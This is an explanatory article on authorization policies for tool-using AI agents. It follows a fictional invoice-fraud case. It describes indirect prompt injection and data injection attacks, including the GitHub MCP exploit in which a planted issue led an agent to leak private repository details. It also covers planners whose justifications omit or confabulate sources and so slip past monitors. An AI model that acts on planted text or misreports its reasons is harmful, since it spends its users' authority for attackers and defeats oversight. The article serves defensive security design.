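# Belief-aware authorization for AI agents: policy languages that take account of where information came from

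## AI agents, access control and a payment example

Belief-aware authorization is a proposed way of deciding what an AI agent may do. Ordinary permissions depend on who is making a request and for what purpose, and belief-aware permissions also depend on where the information behind the request came from. An agent might be allowed to pay an invoice into an account listed in the company's own records, but not into one it knows only from a stranger's email. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) formalized the idea in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents and defences against them. A "belief" here is a statement the agent acts on, together with its recorded source, and the term implies nothing about what goes on inside the model.

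### How an agent works

An agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools and reading their results. The tools are ordinary software, such as a mailbox search, a database query or a payment service. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle. The agent keeps a running text, its context, which starts with the developer's guidelines and a description of each tool, followed by the user's request. The software around the model sends the whole context to the model, which returns either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request to run an operation with named arguments. If the model returns a tool call, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the context and sends everything to the model again. This repeats until the model treats the task as complete.

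Because the context accumulates, a sentence from the first email is still in it when the model writes a payment call six steps later. *PIPETTE* (2026), a paper on testing agents against attack, likewise notes that once one tool result contains planted text, every later context does too.

The model only writes a payment request, which other software carries out. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, therefore place the permission check at the tool call. They treat the model's output as a proposed action and as one input to the authorization decision. Such a check might already matter in many places. They cite a count of 177,436 agent tools, a growing share of which act on the world, created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to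 models.

### Prompt injection

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains that everything in a model's context, including the developer's guidelines, the user's request and a stranger's email, forms a single sequence of tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) and passes through the same layers of the network. These sources deserve very different levels of trust, but no hard boundary inside the model separates instructions from data.

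Older software had a similar problem, which programmers have largely solved. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a database command into a field on a web page, and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the command separate from the user's input, so the database cannot treat the input as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argues that language models have no equivalent remedy, because a model only predicts the next token and makes no underlying distinction between instructions and data. Developers can put outside material between markers or add a warning that it is only data, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such measures as useful engineering practice, not a security boundary.

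An attacker can exploit this gap to steer an agent by planting text in material it reads. This is indirect prompt injection; in the direct kind, the user types the hostile text. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to approve the CV for interview. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes three parties to an indirect injection: a user with a legitimate task, an agent working for that user, and an outside source that the agent consults. The outside source has no authority over the agent, but its text can still direct the agent's actions.

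A planted text need not contain an order. Choi and colleagues separate instruction injection from what they call agent data injection, and their notation makes the difference easy to see. Let I be the instructions, T the trusted data in the context (for example the sender field that the mail service fills in), U the untrusted data (the body of the email), and A the attacker's text. The attacker can write only into U. Instruction injection succeeds when the model behaves roughly as if A stood among the instructions:

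```
model(I, T, U + A)  ≈  model(I + A, T, U)
```

Data injection succeeds when the model behaves roughly as if A stood among the trusted data:

```
model(I, T, U + A)  ≈  model(I, T + A, U)
```

In the second case the agent still does the user's task, but with the attacker's data. When Choi and colleagues tested both attacks against state-of-the-art agent defences, instruction injection succeeded in at most 0.7% of attempts, while data injection succeeded in up to 50%. They attribute the difference to the fact that the defences are designed to stop data from being treated as instructions, and false data can mislead an agent without being treated as an instruction.

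Their attacks involve some forgery, such as making a comment appear to come from a project's maintainer. A simpler, related attack puts a false statement in the body of an email, and the agent acts on it. No text in the email imitates a command or a sender field.

### Reference monitors, roles and attributes

If the model cannot reliably tell whose text to follow, something outside the model has to check its actions. A reference monitor does this by checking every tool call against a policy before the call runs. The idea is much older than AI agents. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported on a US Air Force problem. People with different security clearances needed to share one computer, and a malicious user might alter the operating system to bypass its controls. The study's panel held that adding security to a finished system could not fix this.

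The modern requirement is for a monitor that is tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test, according to the control catalogue of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*. A large language model could hardly meet the last condition, which is a good reason to keep the monitor separate from it.

How well a monitor protects a system depends on the policy it enforces. Administrators write this policy in a policy language, a formal notation for rules that decide whether to allow a requested action. Most policies follow one of two basic models.

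In role-based access control (RBAC), permissions attach to roles, and users or agents hold roles. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, traces its formal version to Sandhu and colleagues in 1996. A rule for a payment agent might read:

```
role accounts_payable may call pay
agent_7 holds role accounts_payable
```

Attribute-based access control (ABAC) is more flexible. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) define it as a method that decides by evaluating attributes of the requester, the object and the operation, and sometimes of the surrounding circumstances, against a policy. Their document, NIST's *Guide to ABAC Definition and Considerations*, uses a hospital as its example: all nurse practitioners in the cardiology department may view the records of heart patients. A newly hired nurse gets access as soon as the hospital records her job and department, and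 nobody has to edit the rule. For the payment agent:

```
allow pay if agent.department = finance and recipient.status = approved_supplier
    and amount <= 10000 and time is within office hours
```

The guide treats a role as one predefined type of attribute. It also says that the policies ABAC can implement are limited only by the policy language and the richness of the available attributes, and that a measure of confidence in an attribute may be used in the decision. A defender of ABAC can therefore fairly reply that the source of a piece of information is just one more attribute. The rule above is a plain attribute check in the sense that it lacks this attribute. It covers the agent, the supplier, the sum and the hour, but not where any of the arguments came from.

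### The confused deputy

Long before language models, other people's input could make a program misuse permissions it had been properly given. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. The company's billing records were in the same directory, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

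The user had no right to access that file, but he got the compiler to use its own right to do so. A program with legitimate rights that is misused by someone who lacks them is called a confused deputy. Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler held authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, and had no way to specify which one to use for a given file.

Banning output to the compiler's directory would block people with good reason to write there, and banning output to the billing file alone would leave the other sensitive files exposed. Each new restriction broke some legitimate program, and the rule for opening a file grew to fourteen Boolean operators. Hardy preferred capabilities. A capability is a reference that both identifies a file and authorizes its holder to write to it, so the user could pass the compiler only authority that the user already had.

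Surapani and colleagues describe prompt injection as a variant of the same failure, in which outside content takes effect with the user's authority. David C goes further and calls language models "inherently confusable". David C argues that engineers could fix Hardy's compiler, but can only limit how likely a language model is to be confused and how much damage results. The safeguards David C emphasizes most are therefore outside the model and constrain what the system can do.

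Provenance is the record of which sources a piece of data came from and what has happened to it since. A trust label is a mark on data that shows how far to trust its source. The security literature calls it an integrity label. These labels go back to Biba's 1977 model, which Tallam sums up as "no read-down, no write-up" (a trusted process may not read less trusted data, and an untrusted one may not write to more trusted data). Taint is the low trust label that data acquires when it depends on an untrusted source. For example, a figure copied from a stranger's email is tainted, and so is a total computed from it.

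One message can contain data with different labels. Choi and colleagues treat the sender field of an email as trusted, because the mail service generates it, but not the subject or body. Even a correct sender field only establishes where the message came from, not that its contents are true.

### Paying the March invoice

The following example is fictional. A user in a company's finance department tells an agent, "Pay the March invoice from Acme." Acme is a regular supplier. The agent can search the mailbox, look up entries in the company's supplier register, and call `pay(recipient, account, amount)`. Only staff can edit the register.

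The agent finds an email from outside the company in the mailbox, with an invoice for 4,200 euros. Acme's account number in the register ends in 4417.

In the honest case, the invoice names the same account, and the agent calls `pay(Acme, …4417, 4200)`. In the attack, a fraudster sends an email containing an identical invoice plus one sentence saying that Acme's bank details have changed and that payment should go to an account ending in 9082. The agent takes the sentence as true and calls `pay(Acme, …9082, 4200)`. The email contains no instruction to abandon the task. The agent still does what the user asked, but the money goes to the fraudster.

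The role rule allows both payments because agent_7 holds the required role and the rule has no condition on the arguments. The attribute rule also allows both, because the agent belongs to finance, Acme is an approved supplier, 4,200 is below the limit and it is office hours. The two calls differ only in the account number, which neither rule checks. The fraudster, who has no right to spend the company's money, can therefore spend it through the agent, which does have that right.

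David C relays a much stricter rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. An outsider cannot make payments from the company's account, so an agent that has read an outsider's email cannot either. This stops the fraud, but it also stops the honest payment, because the agent needs the email to learn the sum of 4,200 euros. The same problem arises in injection attacks generally because, as *PIPETTE* points out, the hostile text arrives alongside harmless data that the agent must read to finish the job.

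| Rule | Honest invoice | Changed bank details |
|---|---|---|
| Role check | Allows | Allows |
| Plain attribute check | Allows | Allows |
| Refuse anything the email influenced | Refuses | Refuses |
| What the company wants | Allow | Refuse |

An administrator would probably suggest comparing the account with the register and refusing any mismatch. That works here, and an ABAC system could do it if someone made the register entry available as an attribute. But when Acme changes banks, the rule blocks a correct payment until staff update the register. Someone also has to foresee that the account number needs checking, and do the same for every argument of every tool, which starts to resemble Hardy's fourteen operators.

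A more general rule would have to accept the amount from the email but reject an account number from the same email, even when both appear in a single tool call. Ideally, it would work without anyone having predicted the particular lie.

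## A rule that makes permission depend on where a belief came from

Shi and colleagues ask for a rule of this general kind in the first version of their survey, from December 2025. They call existing authorization largely "belief-blind", because it may take account of changing circumstances but not of the beliefs behind a request. They want a policy language in which an administrator could write, concisely:

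```
Perm(dangerous action | belief source = untrusted) = False
```

The survey's appendices work out a small version of the rule, with a theorem and a case study. (The second version of the survey compares trust and risk as a ratio instead.)

### Why the check comes at the permission stage

The survey divides the path from input to action into belief, intention and permission. An attack succeeds when the agent adopts a false belief, plans something dangerous because of it, and has permission to carry out the plan. A defender can try to stop the attack at any of these three stages.

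Shi and colleagues are pessimistic about securing an agent's beliefs or intentions. They compare keeping its beliefs clean to removing all malicious data from the internet. Filters for planted text leave the defender reacting to each new trick while attackers learn from every attempt. The model turns beliefs into intentions through reasoning that is not deterministic and cannot be verified. Shi and colleagues conclude that a secure design must assume the agent's intentions are untrustworthy and possibly malicious. That leaves permission, which ordinary software can decide by applying the same rule every time.

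There is only weak evidence for the simpler option of showing the model each item's source and letting it judge for itself. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) found that notes on source and reliability only modestly reduced how often agents adopted wrong results from their tools. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) built 450 controlled tasks that varied the authority of a statement's source while keeping the task, the statement, its position and the policy the same. The trusted and untrusted versions led to different actions 5.4% of the time when the evidence competed and 1.7% of the time when it was supporting. These are not error rates, because many of the unchanged actions may have been right with either source, but they suggest that a source's authority has only a small influence on what agents do.

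### Labels and justifications

In the formal model, a run is a sequence of events in which the agent receives an input, makes a plan, gets permission, executes the action and writes to a log. Each belief consists of a statement φ and a label λ. The label has four parts, which give the statement's source, integrity, age and the path by which it reached the agent.

A planned action has four parts too:

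```
ξ = ⟨α, args, tgt, just⟩
```

Here α is the operation, `args` its arguments, `tgt` its target and `just` a machine-readable justification. The justification contains a list, `just.uses`, of the beliefs behind the action, each with its label. For the honest Acme invoice it might look like this:

```
pay(Acme, …4417, 4200)
just.uses:
    "Pay the March invoice from Acme"     source: user
    "The invoice is for 4,200 euros"      source: outside email
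    "Acme's account ends in 4417"         source: supplier register
```

Under the model, whoever builds the system has two obligations. The first, O1, is to label every input as it arrives, marking unknown or unsigned sources as unverified. The second, O2, is to ensure that the planner (the part of the agent that writes the plan, in practice the language model) cites every belief it used.

A function F then turns each cited belief into a verdict of High or Low trust. It takes a score τ for the evidence behind the statement and a status π for its provenance:

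```
F(τ, π) = High   if τ ≥ θ and π is "attested" or "verified"
        = Low    otherwise
```

The threshold θ is adjustable. A belief has to pass both tests, so a lie can't pass just by being convincing. The fraudster's email could include a letterhead, a plausible reason for the new account and a signature copied from a real employee, and the claim about account 9082 would still be Low because nobody has verified where it came from. A statement from a verified source also fails if there is little evidence for it.

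Each action also gets one of two ratings. High-risk actions include posting to the outside world, writing to external networks and destructive file operations. A payment clearly belongs with them.

### The trace rule and Theorem 1

The central rule is a condition on the whole trace, the recorded sequence of events. No run may contain the execution of a high-risk action if the closest preceding plan cites any belief with Low trust. Shi and colleagues turn this into three rules for the reference monitor:

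- **R1:** refuse a high-risk action that rests on a Low-trust belief.
- **R2:** refuse an action whose justification is missing or unverifiable.
- **R3:** send a high-risk action that rests on High-trust beliefs to a human.

Theorem 1 states that if the system meets O1 and O2 and F is monotone, no high-risk action can run on an intention derived from a Low-trust belief. F is monotone if weaker evidence or weaker provenance never raises trust.

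The proof is by contradiction. Suppose such an action did run. By O1 and O2, a plan must have come before it, and that plan's list must contain every belief the agent used, including the Low-trust one. The monitor therefore refuses under R1, so no permission event occurs, and without permission the action cannot run. Monotonicity prevents an attacker from making a belief look better by stripping information from it. In the proof, anything the planner omits also counts as Low.

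The theorem's guarantee depends almost entirely on its assumptions, and the survey is fairly open about this. It describes the theorem as a safety property about executions and does not claim that the agent's beliefs are correct. If an employee enters a wrong account number in the supplier register, the number has verified provenance and may well be classified as High. The survey also says that the theorem's preconditions fail if a deployer makes justifications optional or chooses an F that is not monotone, and that only fixed, minimal permissions then remain as protection. It says the belief-intention-permission model rests on several strong assumptions and is meant to organize existing work, not to guide future research. This is odd, because the survey also calls for belief-aware policy languages. A charitable interpretation is that R1 to R3 sketch what such a language should be able to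 enforce.

### The GitHub case

The survey applies the rules to a known attack on agents connected to GitHub, a site where programmers store projects in repositories. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. In the survey's reconstruction, an attacker plants instructions in a public issue. The agent reads it and forms the following plan:

```
post_comment(public_issue,
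             content = read_file(private_repo/secret.txt))
```

Without the new rule, the monitor allows this because the agent has permission to read the private repository and to post public comments, so the secret file becomes public.

With the rule switched on, the agent still reads the issue and plans to publish the file. But the monitor refuses, because posting is a high-risk action and its justification cites the issue, which F rates Low. (The survey's before-and-after table lists the result as refusal or human review, although R1 alone requires refusal.) This comparison is a derivation on paper, not an experiment with a running agent.

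The original report, Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), describes something different. Invariant Labs, which sells security tools for agents, staged the attack with demonstration repositories. Its researchers planted an issue on a public repository for a Pacman game, then asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the project's open issues. Willison reproduces the planted text in his commentary on the report, also titled *GitHub MCP Exploited*. The researchers wrote that the project's author deserved more recognition and did not care about privacy. They asked for a chapter about him in the project's README file, based on the READMEs of all his repositories, and for a list of his other repositories. The agent read the private repositories and opened a pull request, a proposed change to the project's files, on the public one. The pull request revealed the names of private repositories, the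 user's plan to move to South America and his salary.

So the real demonstration had no `secret.txt` and no comment, but these details hardly matter, and the survey is right about the basic failure. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* likewise calls the attack a proof of concept that relies on prompt injection and exploits no bug in the server, which can access private data because it works through the user's account. The important difference is the number of steps. The survey puts the reading and the posting into a single plan, which naturally cites the issue, whereas Invariant's agent read the issue, then the private repositories, and only then opened the pull request.

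### Beliefs that act through an earlier step

The trace rule covers only the closest preceding plan. Suppose the agent makes a separate plan for each tool call. Its plan to read the private repositories cites the issue, but reading a file is not among the survey's examples of high-risk actions, so the monitor allows it. If its next plan, to open the pull request, cites only the private files the agent has just read, the list contains no Low-trust belief and R1 does not apply.

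Labels now in use for GitHub data would fit this pattern. The documentation for a package of such labels, on pkg.go.dev, marks issues as untrusted in every case, because attackers can write them. It marks files in private repositories as trusted, because only collaborators can change them. Both labels are sensible. But a final plan that cited only the private files would look well founded, even though a stranger's issue was the reason for making it. (The package itself only supplies labels, and a separate service has to enforce any rule about them.)

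O2 requires the planner to cite the issue again, since the idea of writing about the author came from there. The rule therefore depends on the planner remembering and reporting why it started on a course of action several steps earlier.

The gap between cause and action can be much longer. *The Troy Moment* (2026), a study of how agents respond to impossible tasks and false claims of authority, cites work by Cerruti and colleagues on false permissions stored in an agent's memory, which the agent may later treat as legitimate. In the payment example, the agent might read the fraudster's email on Monday and save a note that Acme has a new account. On Friday it relies on the note to make the payment. If the monitor labels the note as the agent's own record, the justification no longer includes the email. To prevent this, the note would have to carry the email's label, and Shi and colleagues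 point to taint tracking as a way of carrying labels from inputs through to intentions.

R3 adds a second defence. A pull request backed only by trusted files is still a high-risk action, so it goes to a human. But Claude Desktop, the application in the demonstration, already asked users to confirm each tool call by default, and Invariant Labs reports that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

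Two other remedies for the GitHub case do not use justifications. Invariant Labs proposed limiting an agent to one repository per session, regardless of its beliefs or their sources. This would stop the agent when it tried to move from the public repository to a private one. GitHub (2025) added an optional lockdown mode that does depend on the source, but it applies when the agent reads rather than when it acts. In public repositories, it withholds from the agent content written by people who lack permission to change the project. The agent would never see the planted issue, but it would also miss genuine bug reports from strangers, which is a serious drawback for a maintainer who wants help with those reports.

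### Whether the planner's list is complete

A more basic objection concerns O2 itself. The theorem holds only if `just.uses` contains every belief the agent used, but the planner that writes this list is the component under attack and has just read the attacker's text. Shi and colleagues tell designers to assume that the planner's intentions are unverifiable and potentially malicious, which is hard to reconcile with the first step of their proof, where they assume that the planner's account of its own reasons is complete.

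Treating omissions as Low does not solve the problem, because the monitor cannot detect every omission. It can easily detect a missing list, but if the planner used three beliefs and cites only two, the list looks just like a complete list of two.

A monitor could limit the damage by keeping its own records. The survey's log format gives each cited belief an identifier, so the monitor could look up the label itself and ignore the planner's version. Under R2, it could also refuse an action that cites a belief with no matching record. These checks would prevent a planner from inventing a source or upgrading the label of a real one, but it could still leave a source out.

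There is good reason to expect such errors even without deliberate deceit. *Lie to Me* (2026), which examines whether models' written reasoning reflects how they reach their answers, describes earlier experiments in which researchers added biasing cues to prompts, such as attributing an answer to an authority figure. The cues systematically influenced the models' answers, but the models' explanations never mentioned them. The paper also describes another group's finding that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, were substantially more faithful than other models, though that group tested only one kind of hint on one set of questions.

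Lists of sources can be wrong, just as explanations can. *TRACER* (2026) concerns agents that must attach evidence to each claim they generate, which is close to what O2 requires. One common failure it describes is a model citing a retrieved snippet when it relied on an earlier description of an image. An agent handling an invoice could similarly cite the supplier register for an account number it took from the email.

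*Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) reports an experiment in which a user asked a small reasoning model, R1-Qwen-7B, for a haiku about a quark, and the researchers planted the concept "antibiotic". In its written reasoning, the model falsely stated that the user had first asked for a quark and then corrected the request to antibiotics. Falsely attributing a statement to the user is about the worst error a justification could contain, because the user's own request would normally carry the highest trust. The model was small and artificially manipulated, so the example is weak evidence of how often a payment agent would do the same. A monitor that kept the user's messages could also catch this error by checking them for the correction.

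The obvious remedy is to have something other than the planner establish the grounds for an action. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) does this for a related problem, in which someone revokes an approval after an agent has seen it but before the agent acts. It also requires a "justification", but uses the word differently. Its justification includes a permission that is still in force, the current facts on which that permission depends, and a match between the approved action and the one about to run. Different services often hold the information needed to check these conditions. An approval service has a record of whether the approval still stands, and a resource service has a record of whether the file has changed, so neither check relies on the planner's claims. This works because approvals are recorded in a database, but there is no such record of how one email influenced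 a model's decision. A later section considers whether other methods can recover that influence.

One safe way to satisfy O2 without trusting the planner is to count everything in the agent's context as used. The list is then certain to be complete, so the theorem holds. But a single untrusted email in the context will block every later high-risk action.

### The March invoice under R1 to R3

In the payment example, if the planner cites everything it used, as O2 requires, its justification for the honest payment includes the sum from the unverified email. That sum is a Low-trust belief, so R1 blocks the honest payment as well as the fraudulent one.

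| What the planner cites | Honest invoice | Changed bank details |
|---|---|---|
| Request, email and register | Refuses (R1) | Refuses (R1) |
| Nothing | Refuses (R2) | Refuses (R2) |
| Request and register only | Asks a human (R3) | Asks a human (R3) |

With a truthful planner, the outcome is therefore the same as under the strict rule that refuses anything the email influenced. The honest payment reaches a human only if the planner leaves the email out of its justification, and the same omission helps the fraudster. In the bottom right cell, the agent is about to pay account 9082 and cites the register, where Acme's account ends in 4417. A monitor that compared the two numbers would detect the mismatch. R1 to R3 do not require this comparison, because the justification covers the whole action and does not link each argument to the belief it came from. For the same reason, the rules cannot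 accept the amount from the email while rejecting the account number.

The company could first check the invoice, for instance against its own purchase order. The sum would then have verified provenance, F could rate it High, and R1 would no longer block the honest payment. R3 would still send the payment to a human or, as the survey allows in its discussion of the theorem, require extra attestation. So even high trust never lets the agent pay on its own authority. The level of trust determines only whether the monitor refuses or asks, and whether the agent may act alone depends on the risk of the action.

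This could still help a company that already approves every payment by hand. The monitor would refuse some bad requests before anyone had to look at them, and the approver could see from the log that an account number came from an outside email. A company that bought the agent to avoid approving routine invoices by hand would benefit much less.

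## The case for roles, attributes and task-specific limits

The simplest way to avoid judging an agent's beliefs is to give it fewer permissions. If the company's agent can read invoices but has no payment tool, no email can make it pay anyone. The same is true of any action that a policy always forbids. Whoever writes such a policy doesn't have to label inputs or rely on the agent's account of its own reasons, which was the weak point of R1 to R3.

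Fixed rules are also quick to apply. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that deterministic checks took less than a millisecond per step in *Sapien*, an agent policy system built mainly at Google. Because a fixed rule depends only on the request, an administrator can work out what it allows before the agent runs.

### The payment rule in Cedar

Cedar is an open-source authorization language from Amazon Web Services. As Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) explain in *AUTOCEDAR*, a Cedar request has four parts: the principal (who is asking), the action, the resource and the context (facts about the circumstances). A policy consists of permit and forbid rules. Cedar allows a request only if at least one permit rule matches it and no forbid rule does, so it refuses any request that no rule covers.

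Leaving out the office hours, the company's payment rule might look like this:

```
permit (
    principal in Role::"accounts_payable",
    action == Action::"pay",
    resource is Supplier
)
when { resource.approved && context.amount <= 10000 };
```

Here the supplier is the resource, and the amount and account number arrive in the context. The rule contains no information about sources and allows both March payments. To stop the fraud, the company can add a comparison with the supplier register:

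```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource is Supplier)
when { context.account != resource.account };
```

This is probably the best way to handle the March invoice without tracking sources. The rule checks the account number, so it also catches one that the agent misread or made up. The drawback is still the delay when Acme really does change banks, but a company worried about invoice fraud may want that delay.

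The company can also analyse the two rules together. Cedar's symbolic compiler translates policies into logical formulas and compares them over every possible request. The company could use it to check whether its policy permits any payment to an account outside the register. The compiler would either prove that it doesn't or return a request as a counterexample. This is an advantage over testing a few cases because, as Vatsa and colleagues point out, rules that look reasonable individually can combine to allow things nobody intended. Writing a correct policy remains difficult, however.

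Cedar can express a source-based version of the rule as well. Suppose the context includes a list, `account_sources`, of the places the account number came from:

```
permit (
    principal in Role::"accounts_payable",
    action == Action::"pay",
    resource is Supplier
)
when {
    resource.approved && context.amount <= 10000 &&
    ["user", "supplier_register"].containsAll(context.account_sources)
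};
```

If this rule replaces the first one, the honest payment goes through because its account number came from the register, and the fraudulent one fails because 9082 came from an outside email. The amount can still come from the email, since the rule checks only the source of the account number. So the defender of ABAC is right that a source can be an ordinary attribute.

The difficulty is filling in the attribute correctly. An empty list would pass this test, so the software that supplies the list must never leave it blank by mistake. The compiler could prove that every permitted payment lists only the two approved sources, but it cannot check that a list is accurate.

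Cedar itself can't fill the list either. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, describe Cedar as "stateless by design", meaning it keeps no memory between requests. They work around this in the usual way in their own system, which they tested on an agent for medical records. One rule forbids the agent from writing to a patient's record unless it has already retrieved that patient. Separate software checks the earlier steps and passes the result to Cedar as a true-or-false attribute, `current_call_patient_unseen`. An attribute for sources could work the same way if some software can determine the sources.

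Their schema, the file that defines the vocabulary for the rules, provides part of what a source-based payment rule would need by attaching a set of taints to the record of the agent's run. But the context for a tool call includes only a single label and no taints, and the rules described in the policy set use the call's arguments and facts about the session.

Oracle describes a prototype built on Open Policy Agent, an open-source policy engine that does a similar job to Cedar. The prototype bases each decision on who is asking, what they asked the agent to do and what company policy allows. Oracle mentions no attribute for the source of the agent's information. Oracle calls the prototype a reference implementation and not a new service, so the prototype is weak evidence about the products companies already use.

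Fixed rules can also be too strict to be useful. Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs of the medical agent through their rules. Even on tasks with no adversarial prompts, the rules blocked 94% to 100% of the runs in which the agent tried to write to a record, depending on the set-up. These blocks may all have been correct under the policy, which requires the agent to restate the patient's identity and get the user's confirmation before writing. The experiment measured how much of the policy the rules enforced, but not whether an agent could still finish its work under them.

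### Limits written for one task

A permanent policy has to cover every task the agent might receive. Tiffany and colleagues give the example of an agent with a tool for sending money. The agent needs the tool to refund a payment, but not to summarize an inbox. A permanent rule must either leave the tool available during the summary or prevent refunds. The natural response is to write a narrower policy for each task.

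Oracle's prototype does a simple version of this by locking the user's request before the agent starts. If a user asks for this month's sales report, the agent may read the report but not delete it, even though the user has permission to delete it. This isn't enough on its own for the March invoice, because the user asked the agent to pay Acme.

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) lets users grant more specific permissions, each pairing an action with a resource, such as reading the calendar for January 2024. When the agent makes a call, the application works out which permissions the call needs, and AC4A refuses the call unless the user's grants cover all of them. For agents that use a web browser, AC4A hides the parts of a page that the agent may not access.

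In the payment example, the user could let the agent pay only Acme's account 4417. The agent cannot change its own permissions, so nothing in the fraudster's email could add account 9082. But the user would have to look up the account number first, which is part of the work they wanted the agent to do. AC4A also has a setting, which Sharma and Grossman call YOLO, that infers missing permissions and grants them automatically. They say it offers no security beyond a log of what happened.

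Sharma and Grossman evaluate AC4A through case studies of a tic-tac-toe game and a flight booking that involves a calendar, a travel site and a payment wallet. In the game, the agent could not list past games until it was given read permission, and AC4A still blocked it from deleting one. The case studies show that the mechanism works, but they don't measure how many attacks it stops or how many tasks the agent can still complete. Sharma and Grossman compare AC4A to access control in older systems, which cannot prevent phishing or buffer overflows by itself but which every secure system needs.

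#### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025; a different Shi from the survey's) automates more of the work. A language model reads the user's request and writes rules about which tools the agent may call and with which arguments. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. After some tool calls, the model proposes an updated policy, because the call may have returned relevant information, such as the right recipient's name.

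The updating model may itself have read an attacker's text, so Progent does not simply accept its proposals. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that a policy P allows. Progent applies the new policy P′ automatically only if

```
A(P′) ⊆ A(P)
```

A new policy may allow only calls that the old one allowed. A solver for logical formulas checks this. Any proposal that fails the check is an expansion and needs approval, either from a person or from a predefined rule. The agent's permissions therefore cannot grow without approval, a guarantee that Shi, He and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

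Shi, He and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of banking, messaging, travel and office tasks with planted instructions, and on ASB, which covers ten other agent scenarios. GPT-4o ran the agent and wrote the policies. To simulate a careless user, they approved every expansion automatically. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, Progent cut the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. They report that task completion stayed close to that of the unprotected agent.

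Most of the protection came from the first policy, which the model writes before reading anything untrusted. With policy updates switched off, the attack success rate on AgentDojo was 2.5%. The rate was zero when a human reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, and only 6% of updates were expansions that needed a human decision. Attacks designed to trick the model that updates the policy into allowing harmful tools raised the success rate only slightly.

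These results are good, but we learn less from them about false information than about planted instructions. Shi, He and colleagues excluded two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different, legitimate hotel. They argue that an attacker who controls the information doesn't need prompt injection, and that even a human could not detect the manipulation. They also say that Progent cannot stop attacks that stay within the permissions the task requires. The fraudster's email works in much the same way, because it supplies a false detail for a payment that the agent is supposed to make.

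The order in which the agent reads things could matter a great deal here. Suppose the first policy allows a payment to Acme without specifying the account. The agent reads the fraudulent email, and the updating model takes it at face value:

```
before the email:   allow pay when recipient = "Acme"
after the email:    allow pay when recipient = "Acme" and account = "…9082"
```

The second policy allows fewer payments than the first, so Progent would apply it automatically. If the agent then checked the register, adding account 4417 would count as an expansion and require approval. If it had read the register first, the policy could have narrowed to 4417, and adding 9082 would have required approval. This follows from the published algorithm but was not observed in the tests. A careful reviewer could prevent it by rejecting the first policy because it did not specify the account, and Progent's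 tests with human review assume a user who would not give the agent unrestricted use of a payment tool.

#### Sapien

Sapien (October 2026) is stricter about what the policy-writing model may read. The model sees only the user's request and the tool documentation, and it finishes the policy before the agent reads any outside content. The one exception is when the user asks the agent to do whatever is on a to-do list. The policy then includes a gap that the model fills in after the agent fetches the list. Tiffany and colleagues defend this by arguing that the user has delegated those instructions to the list, as if its text had been part of the request.

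A Sapien policy describes the permitted sequences of tool calls and can refer to the results of earlier calls. One of the examples in the paper happens to be a request to pay an Acme invoice. Its policy makes the agent read the invoices first, pay only Acme and use an amount that it found in them. A policy for the March invoice could go further:

```
(search_mailbox@mail)* . get_supplier(name="Acme")@register .
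    pay(recipient = "Acme",
        account   = PREDICATE(matches_register),
        amount    = PREDICATE(appears_in_mail))
```

The dots mean "then", the star means "any number of times", and `@register` saves the result of the lookup under that name. The two predicates are short functions that compare the proposed arguments with the saved results. This policy allows the honest payment and refuses the fraudulent one without trust labels. It also doesn't require working out what influenced the model, because the account number only has to match the register.

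Yet the policy still contains a judgement about sources. It treats the register as the authority on account numbers and the mailbox as good enough for amounts. The user's request, "Pay the March invoice from Acme", mentions neither source. If the policy-writing model accepted any account number in the invoice, Sapien would allow the fraud. So a person or model has to decide which source to believe for each argument, although they can do this before the attacker's text arrives.

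Tiffany and colleagues tested security by assuming that an attacker already controlled the agent completely, then checking whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. They also assumed that the attacker could fool every later check by a language model on text the attacker controlled. They compared Sapien with a simple list of permitted tools for each task, using AgentDojo and Toolathlon, which has longer tasks and more than 600 tools. The table gives the share of attacks that each policy ruled out.

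| Test | Tool list | Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: 949 attacks, range across four models | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon: 212 attacks, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon subset: 40 attacks, range across four models | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

These figures are not comparable with Progent's. Progent's tests measured how often planted text actually misled an agent, so the model's own resistance helped lower the numbers. Sapien's method does not take that resistance into account.

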